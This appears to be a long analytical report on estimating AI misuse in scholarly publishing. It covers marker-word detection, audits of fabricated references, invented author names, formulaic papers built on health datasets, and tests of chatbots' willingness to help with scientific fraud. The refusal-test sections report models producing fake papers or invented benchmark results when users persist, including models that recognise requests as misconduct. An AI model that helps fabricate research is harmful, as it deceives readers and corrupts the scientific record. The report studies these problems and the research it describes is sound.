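Most of this use breaks no rule against using AI. Nearly all of 5,114 journals in one survey allow authors to use AI for writing and editing, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed*. But most authors who use it don't disclose it. The study behind that report, *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025), searched papers for statements about AI use and excluded the many that described AI in the experiments rather than in the writing. Only 0.1% of papers disclosed using AI for writing. Physics World's *Scientists are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal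 mandates* (2026) reports that the study covered 5.2 million papers and found rapid growth in AI use in every discipline. At the AACR, which requires disclosure, fewer than a quarter of authors complied.

The amount of misuse therefore depends on the definition. If every undeclared use counts, most biomedical papers published in late 2025 involve misuse. If only fabricated research counts, the wording data provide no estimate of it. A middle position, that authors must declare substantial help but not light editing, is hard to apply because nobody has agreed where light editing ends. Bradford reports in *The Scientist* that Glynn wants publishers to drop the exemption for light editing for this reason. But authors may have understandable reasons for not declaring use, including the fear that editors will trust their work less.

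Kousha and Thelwall searched Scopus titles and abstracts from 2024 for twelve terms that language models favour. At least one appeared in 262 of 1,657 retracted papers (15.8%), compared with 8.1% of other papers. The difference could reflect a link between model use and fraud, but they present it as an observation that might suggest hypotheses, not as evidence of cause.

Their caution is justified, because a gap like this can arise even if model use and fraud are unrelated. Suppose the terms appear in 20% of papers from one group of countries and 5% of papers from elsewhere, and that within each group fraudulent papers are no more likely than honest ones to contain them. If authors in the first group wrote 70% of the retracted papers but only 20% of the others, the terms would appear in 15.5% of retracted papers and 8% of the rest, which almost matches the real figures.

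The terms would be a poor screening tool even if the link were real. For every retracted paper that contained one, about 940 other papers did too, and 84% of the retracted papers contained none. Publishers will retract more papers from 2024 in the coming years, but it would take an enormous number of retractions to make the terms useful for screening.

Treating model-typical wording as suspicious would also do the most harm to people with the best reasons to use a model. In *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) applied mixture estimation to more than two million biomedical papers. After ChatGPT's release, the estimated share of model-written sentences rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in papers from non-English-speaking countries, and from 5.7% to 17.1% in papers from English-speaking ones. It rose by 10.2 percentage points in China and 3.5 in the Netherlands, where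 adults' English is among the best in the world. The share also grew faster in papers from lower-ranked institutions, and in those whose corresponding author, who usually oversees the paper, was early in their career or had fewer publications and citations.

Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 72% of 2025 papers from countries without a native English-speaking majority involved a language model, compared with 37% from English-speaking countries. A journal editor who questioned every model-assisted paper would question honest authors in the first group about twice as often, and those authors probably find it hardest to pay for professional editing. Part of the gap may come from detection, since Kobak and colleagues suggest that native speakers could be better at noticing and removing a model's odd word choices. The rule would still be unfair in that case, because it would punish some authors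 for model use that it missed in others.

It is also unclear whether editors already react this way. Editors at the AACR were much more likely to reject manuscripts with flagged text before peer review, wherever the authors worked. The editors may have disliked the style, or authors with weak papers may have relied more on chatbots.

A tool that looks for faults in the content avoids some of these problems. Springer Nature built one that detects AI-generated nonsense and gave it to the STM Integrity Hub in 2025, according to *Springer Nature donates its unique AI tool that identifies problematic text* (2025). Nonsense is a good reason to stop a paper regardless of who or what wrote it. But a paper mill with a good chatbot can produce a fabricated paper that makes sense, and such a tool would probably miss it.

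Wording is more useful for studying fraud when other evidence has already identified the fraudulent papers. For instance, researchers could compare the wording of papers that match authorship advertisements with that of ordinary papers from the same countries, journals and years. This would show how much paper mills had switched to language models, but not how much misuse uplift resulted.

### How the traces fade

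All of these methods become less reliable as people and models change. New models may tend to use different words from the ones that revealed early models. *Prevalence of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Text in Neurosurgical Publications* warns that detectors designed for earlier models have significant limitations on text from more recent ones.

Authors also learn which words look suspicious. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Geng and Trotta on how authors deliberately avoid them. The clearest case is "delve", which began to decline in preprint abstracts in 2024, soon after commentators started mocking it. Kousha and Thelwall's full-text data suggest that some other words have at least stopped spreading. "Pivotal", for example, appeared in about 15% of PubMed Central papers in both 2024 and 2025, although "underscore" rose from about 20% to nearly 30%. Kousha and Thelwall think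 authors keep "underscore" because it sounds normal in a scientific paper, whereas "delve" and "showcase" do not.

A word that signals model use can therefore become less common even as model use grows. Suppose a word appears in 2% of human abstracts and 30% of model-assisted ones, and 30% of all abstracts are model-assisted. The word then appears in 10.4% of all abstracts. A few years later, half of all abstracts are model-assisted, but authors delete the word half the time, so it appears in 15% of model-assisted abstracts. Its overall share falls to 8.5%, even though model use has risen by two thirds.

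Imitation has the opposite effect. People who read a lot of model-written text may start to use the words that models overuse, and there is some evidence that this has happened in speech. Abstracts written without a model's help would then add to the apparent excess. Kobak's and Holzwarth's teams both expect imitation to have a smaller and slower effect than direct editing, which is plausible for the first few years. That assumption weakens with time, because the last papers written before ChatGPT are now four years old and projections from them have to extend further.

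Researchers can repair some of the damage by looking for new marker words each year with the excess-word method and by using fresh samples from current models in the mixture method. But they can't replace a large, recent collection of text by people whom models have not influenced.

An honest author may delete "delve" because it has become a cliché, while a paper mill may delete it to get past a detector. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 230 publications and institutional records, and counted a change as evasion only if it responded to a control. They found strong evidence that AI has increased the production of papers and that institutions have responded with new safeguards, but they describe how people adapt after a new policy as "less directly observed".

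In late 2023 the AACR banned peer reviewers from using generative AI, and the number of comments flagged by a detector fell from 46 to 34 before it began to climb again. Evanko and Di Natale describe the fall as more than 50%, but these figures give 26%, and with counts this small the fall could be chance. If it was real, some reviewers may have obeyed the ban, while others may have kept using a model and rewritten its text until it read like their own. The detector would give the same result for both, which makes hidden use hard to observe.

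## References to works that do not exist

An author can hide a chatbot's style by rewriting the text, but this doesn't make its references real. If a model has cited a paper that nobody wrote, anyone can search for the paper and find no record of it.

Models invent references because they are trained to predict sequences of words, and for this reason *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* predicts that the problem will never go away completely. References follow a rigid pattern of surnames, year, title and journal, so a model can produce a convincing one by combining a real expert's name with a likely title, without looking anything up. Researchers call such plausible but false output a hallucination.

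Early chatbots often cited works that did not exist. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 84 short literature reviews, and 55% of the citations from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were to nonexistent works. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, found more invalid or inconsistent references when they set stricter citation requirements, perhaps because a model that has to supply a source will make one up if it can't produce a real one.

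Non-existent references are an unusually good trace of model use because a cited work either exists or doesn't. Other traces are more ambiguous, since people wrote "delve" long before ChatGPT and text detectors give only a score. Researchers can also get a baseline by counting the references they can't find in papers from before chatbots. Reviews have found errors in about one in four references in medical journals, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). But usually the cited article was real and the author had the page number wrong or misreported its findings. Inventing a whole reference by hand took some effort, and few people had a reason to do it when real papers were easy to find.

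### An audit of four archives

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which hold preprints (papers that authors post without waiting for peer review).

Their software extracted the title of each reference and searched two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, for a similar one. It found no match for 4.9% of references. Some of these were to non-academic sources, and the software had misread the titles of others. The team cut the unmatched share to 2.33% by using a language model to remove the non-academic references, then to 1.54% by extracting the titles again. They searched Google Scholar for the rest.

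A reference that fails all these searches may still be genuine, because no database is complete. The team therefore estimated only the overall share of invented references. The share with no match had been fairly stable until late 2022, so they treated that level as the rate of ordinary errors and used a regression to estimate the excess, much as Kobak and colleagues did with word frequencies. If 1% of references had no match in 2022 and 1.4% had none in 2025, the estimate would be 0.4%, but it wouldn't show which references were invented.

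| Archive | Papers checked | Non-existent share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 (a 10% sample) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four archives gained 146,932 non-existent references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued until December. PubMed Central accounts for almost two thirds of the August total. Its count is too large to have come from the sample alone, so it must have been scaled up, and most of the annual estimate therefore depends on a sample of one tenth of PubMed Central.

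The team calls the estimate conservative, partly because it counts only references whose titles don't exist, so a real title with invented authors passes the test. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, found a reference like this, with the right title and venue but entirely the wrong authors. The Google Scholar step can also miss invented references. It accepts a title that several papers cite, even if there is no record of the work itself, so an invented reference would count as real once several papers had copied it.

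The estimate could also be too high, since it assumes that ordinary errors stayed at their earlier level. Authors may now cite more software pages, or more papers too new to be listed in databases. If such changes added 0.1 percentage points to the unmatched share, they would account for nearly half of the bioRxiv estimate but only a twentieth of SSRN's. They are unlikely to explain the whole rise, because on arXiv the excess was larger in fields where the wording of abstracts suggested more model use (a correlation of 0.44) and in individual papers with more of that wording.

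### An audit of biomedical papers

*The Lancet* published the second audit in May 2026. A team led by Maxim Topaz, a health data researcher at Columbia University, examined 2,471,758 open-access papers that had appeared in PubMed Central since January 2023. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that the papers contained 125.6 million references. The team checked the 97.1 million that carried a PMID, PubMed's identification number for a paper, and excluded the other 23%.

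Unlike Zhao's team, Topaz's team judged each reference individually. According to CIDRAP, the software retrieved the record for the PMID and compared it with the details in the reference. A series of filters removed harmless discrepancies, and the software then searched for the cited work in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If it found the work under a different number, the team recorded a reference error. If the work was in none of the four, they recorded a fabrication.

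A false-positive rate of just 0.01% over 97 million references would produce about 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the 4,046 fabricated references that the audit reported. Topaz told the Chinese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that false alarms were the hardest technical problem. The team added screening by a language model and had independent reviewers check the results, which gave a precision of 91%. Roughly 360 of the 4,046 were therefore probably false alarms, or one for every 270,000 references checked.

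News reports have given two different rates, which are easy to confuse. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* counts fake references per 10,000 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the share of papers with at least one, which was one in 2,828 in 2023. Put in the same units, the two are consistent:

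| | 2023 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake references per 10,000 papers | about 4 | 56.9 |
| Papers with a fake reference, per 10,000 | 3.5 | 36.1 |
| Fake references per affected paper | 1.1 | 1.6 |

The audit has no data from before ChatGPT, so 2023 has to serve as its background rate, which is reasonable given the delay between writing and publication. Topaz's team compared later rates with the 2023 rate but did not subtract it. False alarms may have made the growth look smaller. If they were spread evenly, they would add about 1.5 per 10,000 papers in every period. Without them, the rate would have risen from about 2.5 to 55.4 per 10,000, or 22-fold instead of 14-fold.

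### Why the two totals are so far apart

Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 non-existent references in one month, twice as many as Topaz's team found in more than three years. Topaz's team checked about 39 references per paper and found 51.3 fake ones per 10,000 papers in late 2025, or 0.013% of the references checked. Zhao's figure for August was 0.27%, about 20 times higher.

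Most of the gap probably comes from the PMIDs. An invented paper has no PMID of its own, so a reference to it can enter the audit only if a person or software has attached another paper's number. Many invented references were probably among the 23% that Topaz's team excluded. Practical Neurology notes that the team measured precision but not recall, so nobody knows how many fake references it missed. Zhao's figure may include some ordinary errors. The true level is therefore uncertain. The trend is much better supported than either total, because both audits found the steepest rise beginning in mid-2024.

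Smaller audits also found an increase. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with non-existent references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, and half of those papers were from the most recent meeting. In the computing education audit, confirmed cases at the main conference rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

That audit began with 464 candidates and confirmed only 30 after checking them by hand. Skipping the manual check can invalidate a finding. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdrew its own earlier finding that 17% of the references in a set of AI survey papers could not be traced. Software that reads references from PDFs can garble titles and identifiers, and the garbled references look exactly like hallucinated ones. Zhao's team also read many references from PDFs, but subtracting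 the earlier rate removes these errors as long as they stay equally common over time.

Publication delay explains only part of the timing. Topaz's team points out that biomedical papers take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so model-assisted papers would appear in large numbers from mid-2024. But a paper submitted in December 2022 would have appeared by mid-2023, so the other year of delay needs a different explanation. Authors may have used chatbots to edit text before they trusted them to find sources, or, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, newer tools that search the web and assemble citations may have changed how people work. In either case, the number of non-existent references depends on what authors use models for as well as how many use them.

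### Carelessness, padding and paper mills

Topaz began the audit after citing a paper that did not exist. Topaz had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and, knowing that models hallucinate, had checked every reference. A journal editor still questioned one of them, which the chatbot had added. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes similar errors in an editorial co-written by editors of a higher education journal. At least nine of its 31 references did not exist or named the wrong journal or authors.

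The distribution of fake references suggests that such slips are common. In Topaz's audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of arXiv papers with some, but no more than 10%, of their references unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by 0.1 points. On SSRN, though, the share with at least half unmatched grew by 2 points, so papers with many unmatched references are not rare everywhere.

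Inexperience probably also plays a part. On arXiv, senior authors whose papers had non-existent references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than senior authors in the comparison group. The gap had largely closed by 2025, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that models help inexperienced or careless researchers publish more. Some of the narrowing may be ordinary career progress, because the team matched comparison papers by field and date, not by the author's experience.

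Other cases look worse. A 2025 paper on urinary surgery had 18 fake references among the 30 that Topaz's team could check, each tailored to the paper's narrow topic and credited to real urologists. That could be deliberate padding, or an author may have asked a chatbot for a reference list and pasted it in unread. The team also found 11 papers in one surgical journal with the same two core authors. They covered gene-editing diagnostics, AI-guided vaccines and gut bacteria, and contained 15 fake references in total. The shared authorship and odd mix of topics made this group stand out, and the pattern is typical of a paper mill. Counting fakes would not have singled the group out, because it averaged 1.4 per paper, the same as all affected papers.

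Topaz told 林 that the audit shows the problem exists but doesn't establish why, and that paper mills, changes in journal indexing and weak peer review may all have contributed. Estimates of misuse call for even more caution. A non-existent reference is strong evidence that someone used a model but poor evidence that anyone intended to deceive. Even a paper mill's invented references may not be evidence of uplift, because the mill could have copied a reference list from a real paper instead.

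Intent doesn't always determine whether an invented citation is misconduct. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* argues that an invented citation can be provable misconduct under US federal regulations when citations function as data. The list of trials in a meta-analysis seems to qualify, but a stray reference in an introduction probably doesn't.

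### Authors who do not exist

Models also invent researchers and tend to reuse the same names. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked 20 versions of three companies' models to make up experts, with 30 prompts of each type. One version of Claude used the name Elena Vasquez in about two thirds of its replies to requests for a single expert, and often paired her with a Marcus Chen. A version of Google's Gemini used the name Aris Thorne in 93% of such replies.

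The researchers then looked for these names in academic databases. Because real people may share the names, the researchers checked whether anyone with that name worked in the stated field at the stated institution. Their largest find was on Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. Anyone with a free account can upload a document there and receive a DOI, the permanent identifier that scholarly databases rely on. The researchers searched Zenodo for two journals that don't exist and found 1,655 records presented as articles from them. Elena Vasquez was the name most often listed as an author, on 77 records, although this search had not used it.

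These records are much better evidence of deception than a fake reference is. Their stated publication dates run from 2020 to 2023, but the DOI system's timestamps show that 99% were registered in March and April 2026. Failing to check a chatbot's output doesn't explain hundreds of backdated papers. The dates could also make uplift look smaller, because an analyst who sorted the records by stated year would place most of this fraud before or just after ChatGPT's release and so overestimate the background rate.

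The count is weak evidence about journals, however, because Zenodo doesn't review uploads and one person with a script could have produced the whole batch. The names may not stay useful for long. The name Elena Vasquez appeared in only 6% of replies from a 2026 version of Claude. Brzozowski told Maiberg (2026), in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, that tracing a text to a particular model by its names may also become less accurate as text containing them spreads online and other models are trained on it.

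### Checks and penalties

Peer review catches few non-existent references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to publication and found that 85% of the non-existent references remained in the journal version. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 97 researchers for *GhostCite*, and 77% of the reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. ArXiv's moderators don't systematically audit reference lists. They reject many of the worst manuscripts for other reasons, but an estimated 79% of non-existent references get past them.

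In 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they failed to check a model's output, such as references that don't exist. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, notes that the rule lets authors use AI but punishes them for not checking its output. Tay also describes retractions over fake references, including that of a Springer Nature book on machine learning in which the publisher could not verify 25 of 46 references.

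Such retractions are still rare. When Topaz's team did its audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, though many were recent and retractions are slow. The team wants journals to verify references automatically before peer review and research-integrity databases to add a category for fake references. Some publishers already screen for non-existent works through the STM Integrity Hub. A few editors go further. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to tell scholars that a hallucinated citation had involved their work.

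Automatic checks would protect readers, but they would also make fake references a weaker trace of language model use. Free tools can now compare a whole reference list with the main databases at once. Honest authors and careful paper mills that use these tools will remove the fakes before submitting. If non-existent references became less common after journals adopted the checks, that would show that people had cleaned up their reference lists, but not whether the research had improved.

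### When models can search

Many chatbots now search the web before answering, and specialised academic tools also use ordinary code to confirm that each cited paper was among the search results. Tay tested 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind. A verification service flagged seven as suspicious, but all seven cited real papers and only got details wrong. Better models may remove the trace left by invented references even without such checks. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated Walters and Wilder's prompts with recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that the models rarely invented citations.

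Other tests this year were less encouraging. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* tested GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 on questions about neurological intensive care and found that 28% of 300 references did not exist. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* found hallucinated citations from every AI tool it tested except OpenEvidence. The results depend on the model, the topic and whether the tool searches, and authors don't all use the newest system.

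The number of non-existent references that reach print is roughly a product:

*non-existent references in print = references suggested by models × share invented × share that nobody removes*

Suppose models suggest a million references in one year, 20% are invented, and authors and editors miss a tenth of those, so 20,000 are published. If models later suggest five million but invent only 2%, the number falls to 10,000, even though authors rely on models five times as much. A paper mill whose chatbot can look up papers will attach real references to a fabricated experiment.

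Web search does more to prevent references to nonexistent works than to ensure that real sources support the claims. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested models in *HalluHard* on difficult conversations that required citations. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of reference errors on research questions from 38.6% to 7%, and the rate at which cited sources failed to support the content from 83.9% to 29.5%. With search, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a similar rate of reference errors, but its content error rate was still 51.6%.

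Once non-existent references become rare, researchers could count claims that the cited paper doesn't support, but these would be a much weaker trace of model use. Someone has to read the paper and judge what it shows, which is slow and open to dispute. People also misreported sources long before chatbots, so the background rate would be high, and an increase caused by models would be much harder to detect.

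## Mass-produced papers: what models agree to write and what gets published

A language model can add to academic fraud only if it produces what a fraudster asks for, and researchers can test whether it does without waiting for papers to appear. In January 2026, Alexander Alemi, an Anthropic researcher working in a personal capacity, and Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded arXiv, posted results from one such test, the Academic Fraud Inclination Metric. They wanted to know how easily people could get chatbots to produce papers for arXiv, where submissions had surged.

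Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a test in which 13 models were given five classes of request, ranked by malice. In the mildest class, a curious amateur has some ideas about gravity and asks where to post them. In the worst, a user wants to damage a competitor by submitting obviously flawed papers in the competitor's name. Another language model judged how much each reply helped the user.

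GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when the user asked only once. But when the user kept the conversation going with simple replies such as "can you tell me more", all the models helped with at least some requests, either by complying fully or by giving useful information. Versions of Claude resisted repeated requests best, while versions of xAI's Grok and early versions of GPT did worst. In one case, Grok-4 wrote a machine-learning paper with invented benchmark results, although it described the paper as fictional.

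Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, did most of the work of designing and running the experiment, so Claude's good result needs support from elsewhere. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) provides some. It tested 16 models released between 2024 and 2026 and also found a Claude model relatively robust. Its two judges, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, agreed on 96% of replies.

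The results also depend on what counts as help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a similar but stricter test, which counts only replies that contain fake scientific content. Opus 4.6 produced such content for one of 90 prompts, and Scientific American reports a figure of over 30% for Grok-3. With only 90 prompts, the true rate for Opus 4.6 could be as high as 6%.

SciIntBench is larger, with 270 research scenarios, each written as four requests for misconduct and one legitimate request. On average, models refused 79% of the most open requests for misconduct but only 28% of the most disguised. Newer models usually refused more often than older ones from the same company, but the gap between open and disguised requests remained. Part of that gap comes from the test's wording. Many of the most open prompts ask only whether an action is acceptable, so a model that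 answers "no" is counted as refusing even though it wasn't asked to do the work. When requests were still open but asked for the work itself, the refusal rate was 56%.

Failure to recognise misconduct explains little of the models' compliance. Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, asked eight of the models to judge the requests without carrying them out. The models identified 91% of the most disguised requests as misconduct, yet refused only about a third of them when asked to carry them out. They also labelled about a quarter of the legitimate requests as misconduct, so the 91% partly reflects how readily they suspect wrongdoing. Compliance with all the requests that a model had recognised as misconduct ranged from 5.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 72.5% for GPT-4o.

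An instruction to assess each request before answering raised the refusal rate from 58% to 87%, while refusals of legitimate requests rose from 2% to 6%. This is an easy improvement for a company that runs a chatbot, but it would do little against a paper mill that connects its own software to a model, because the mill would write the instructions. The newest model in either study dates from March 2026, so these rates may not hold for later models.

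### Why compliance is not uplift

The average compliance rate across models is a poor guide to what a determined fraudster can get, because someone who wants a fake paper can choose the most compliant model. Suppose two models each comply with 70% of fraudulent requests, and one developer cuts its model's rate to 5%. The average falls to 37.5%, but a paper mill can switch to the other model, which still complies with 70% of requests.

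Some models also lack the usual safety training. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) found that models gave limited help overall with other kinds of fraud, but 22.5% of results from "uncensored" models scored at least four out of six for practical usefulness. A model that anyone can download stays available even after its developer releases a safer version.

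Refusals may deter casual users more than paper mills. A student who is unsure about inventing data might give up after one refusal, but a mill has good reason to try again. Tests that make a single request may therefore measure misuse by students better than misuse by mills.

None of these tests measures what a paper mill could have done without a chatbot. A mill that already has a template may save a few hours by using one, or may have managed just as well without it. Many requests that would help a mill also never mention fraud. Asking a chatbot to describe a regression on public health data is ordinary scientific work, even if the same customer asks for it 50 times with different variables. No refusal test would count this as misuse, and papers of this kind have become very common.

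### Formulaic papers from a US health survey

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines about 10,000 people in the United States in each two-year cycle. Its latest release has over 700 variables, and anyone can download the data. Mainous (2025) points out in *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* that a respected public database gives a paper instant credibility, and that a mill that uses one doesn't have to invent results or manipulate images.

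It also offers many possible papers, because its 700 variables form about 245,000 pairs. Even if no two variables were related, about 12,000 pairs would pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance.

In *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) looked for papers that linked one such variable to one health condition. They searched PubMed and Scopus for titles containing "NHANES", a form of "association" or "correlation", and either "cross-sectional" or "population". Two researchers screened the results and a third settled disagreements, which left 341 papers published between January 2014 and 9 October 2024.

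| Year of publication | Papers |
|---|---|
| 2014–2020 | 25 (about 4 a year) |
| 2021 | 11 |
| 2022 | 33 |
| 2023 | 82 |
| 2024, to 9 October | 190 |

The study gives an average of four papers a year for 2014 to 2021, but its other totals imply 11 in 2021, so the rise had already begun. The count then tripled in 2022, when almost none of the authors could have used ChatGPT. It grew two and a half times in 2023 and, if the pace to October continued, tripled again in 2024 to about 246. Growth therefore began before ChatGPT, and its rate did not increase after the release. But the early numbers are small, and growth this fast usually slows down, so models may have helped to sustain it.

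The statistical problems are easier to establish than the cause. Most papers examined one predictor at a time, although conditions such as depression have many causes that affect one another. Many also used only part of the available data without explaining why. Of 14 papers on a blood-based index of inflammation, 10 left out years that were available. Two of them studied diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other with data from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had data from 1999 to 2020. Authors who can choose the years freely have more chances to find a significant result.

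Testing many predictors separately creates a similar problem. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real association, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if it is below 0.05. One test in 20 will pass by chance, so people who run many tests need a stricter standard. Suchak and colleagues took 28 papers that each reported a different significant association with depression and treated them as one set of tests. They ranked the p-values from smallest to largest and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction:

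*corrected p-value = p-value × number of tests × 3.93 / rank*

The factor 3.93 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/28, and it allows for tests that are related to one another. A paper on muscle mass had a p-value of 0.008 and shared 15th place in the ranking. Its corrected value is 0.008 × 28 × 3.93 / 15, or 0.059, which is no longer significant. Only 13 of the 28 associations remained significant after the correction.

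That result depends on the correction method. A common alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, omits the factor of 3.93. Under it, all 28 associations would have stayed significant, because the largest p-value was 0.044. But researchers almost certainly ran more than 28 tests. If they had run 120 and published only the 28 significant results, Benjamini–Hochberg would also leave 13. The exercise is good evidence that many of these findings are fragile, but it can't show which ones are false.

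Suchak and colleagues don't attribute any of the 341 papers to a paper mill, and they note that the data and statistics in a single paper may be sound. It is therefore debatable whether such a paper is misuse. It could come from an honest doctor with a weak grasp of statistics or from a business that sells authorship on hundreds of similar papers.

### Papers that repeat one another

Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) looked for a clearer fault, redundancy, in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*. They counted an NHANES paper as redundant if it tested the same predictor against the same condition in the same national population as another paper, with only minor changes such as different survey years. They found 411 such papers from January 2021 to July 2025. One association, between a measure of oxidative balance and chronic kidney disease, appeared six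 times in a single year.

Redundant papers rose 17-fold, from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled, from 2,535 to 5,182. The search may exaggerate this difference. The team built its list of predictors and conditions from earlier work on suspect papers and added topics from recent literature, so the list probably favours subjects that became fashionable late in the period.

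Some of the repetition may be innocent, since authors often submitted papers on the same subject at nearly the same time, before they could have read each other's work. Journals have less excuse, since in 67 cases a journal published the same pairing again, 29 of them in *Frontiers in Nutrition*.

Repetition can also mislead readers about how strong the evidence is. The team found three papers that linked low vitamin D to depression in NHANES data. In a more careful analysis of the same survey, the association disappeared after accounting for diet quality and access to food. The three simpler papers had 30 citations between them, and the more careful paper had two.

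Maupin and colleagues had language models rewrite published studies to see whether a chatbot could produce such papers. The results stayed below the usual warning levels of a leading plagiarism checker. This makes it plausible that models contributed to the increase, but they acknowledge that they can't tell from their count of duplicates how people produced them.

### The surge in other health datasets

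*Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) extended the search to 36 health and biomedical datasets. It counted the papers that mentioned each dataset in the title or abstract, and used the counts from 2014 to 2022 to forecast those for 2023 to 2025. For nine datasets, the 2025 count was above the forecast's 95% confidence interval.

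| Dataset | Contents | Growth in papers, 2022–2025 | Country with the largest rise | That country's papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC WONDER | US public health statistics | 17.4× | Pakistan | 1 → 553 |
| TriNetX | Hospital records | 8.0× | United States | 205 → 1,309 |
| FAERS | US reports of drug side effects | 5.6× | China | 102 → 843 |
| FinnGen | Finnish genetic data | 5.5× | China | 76 → 569 |
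| Global Burden of Disease | Estimates of illness and death | 3.2× | China | 427 → 2,389 |
| CHARLS | Survey of older people in China | 2.9× | China | 442 → 1,208 |
| NHANES | US health survey | 2.4× | China | 856 → 4,043 |
| UK Biobank | British health and genetic data | 2.3× | China | 463 → 1,596 |
| MIMIC | Intensive care records | 2.3× | China | 381 → 1,017 |

Together, these datasets appeared in 23,005 papers in 2025, three times the 2022 total of 7,655. That was 11,577 more papers than forecast, or about half the output. Spick and colleagues describe the papers above the trend as potentially misleading, but didn't read them individually. Some may be good research, since UK Biobank, for instance, released new data over the period.

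The excess is also sensitive to the forecast. Subtracting the excess from the total leaves 11,428 expected papers, which implies growth of about 14% a year after 2022. By Maupin and colleagues' count, papers using NHANES grew by 30% between 2021 and 2022. If papers using all nine datasets had continued to grow at that rate, the expected total would have been about 16,800 and the excess about 6,200. One year of growth is a weak basis for a forecast, so these figures only illustrate the sensitivity.

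The selection of datasets also pushes the excess up. The total includes only the nine datasets whose paper counts exceeded their forecasts, while papers using some other datasets became less common, such as those using The Cancer Genome Atlas, which fell by about a fifth. If a researcher switched from that atlas to FinnGen, the new paper would count towards the excess, but nothing would be subtracted for the atlas paper that went unwritten.

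### Rival explanations for the surge

Language models are one of several possible causes, and each would leave a somewhat different pattern.

| Possible cause | Expected timing | Expected countries and datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier data access | Growth begins when data become easier to download | Many countries; mainly open datasets |
| Ready-made analysis code | Growth follows the release of the code | Many countries; datasets that have such code |
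| Paper-mill templates | Sudden growth at different times, as mills discover each dataset | Countries where mills have customers; similar titles and methods |
| Publication incentives | Growth follows changes in hiring or promotion rules | Particular countries, across many datasets |
| Journal capacity | Growth when journals accept more, and a fall when they tighten their rules | Many countries; papers concentrated in a few journals |
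| Language models | Growth from 2023 | Many countries, especially where English is a barrier; most datasets |

Easier access doesn't explain the choice of datasets very well. Use of The Cancer Genome Atlas fell even though software can retrieve its data automatically, while use of TriNetX, which requires an institutional licence, grew eightfold. Rudan, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* that researchers must apply to use UK Biobank, although some of its genetic results are open to everyone. Analysis code probably helped, but a package for retrieving NHANES data existed by 2016, years before the surge.

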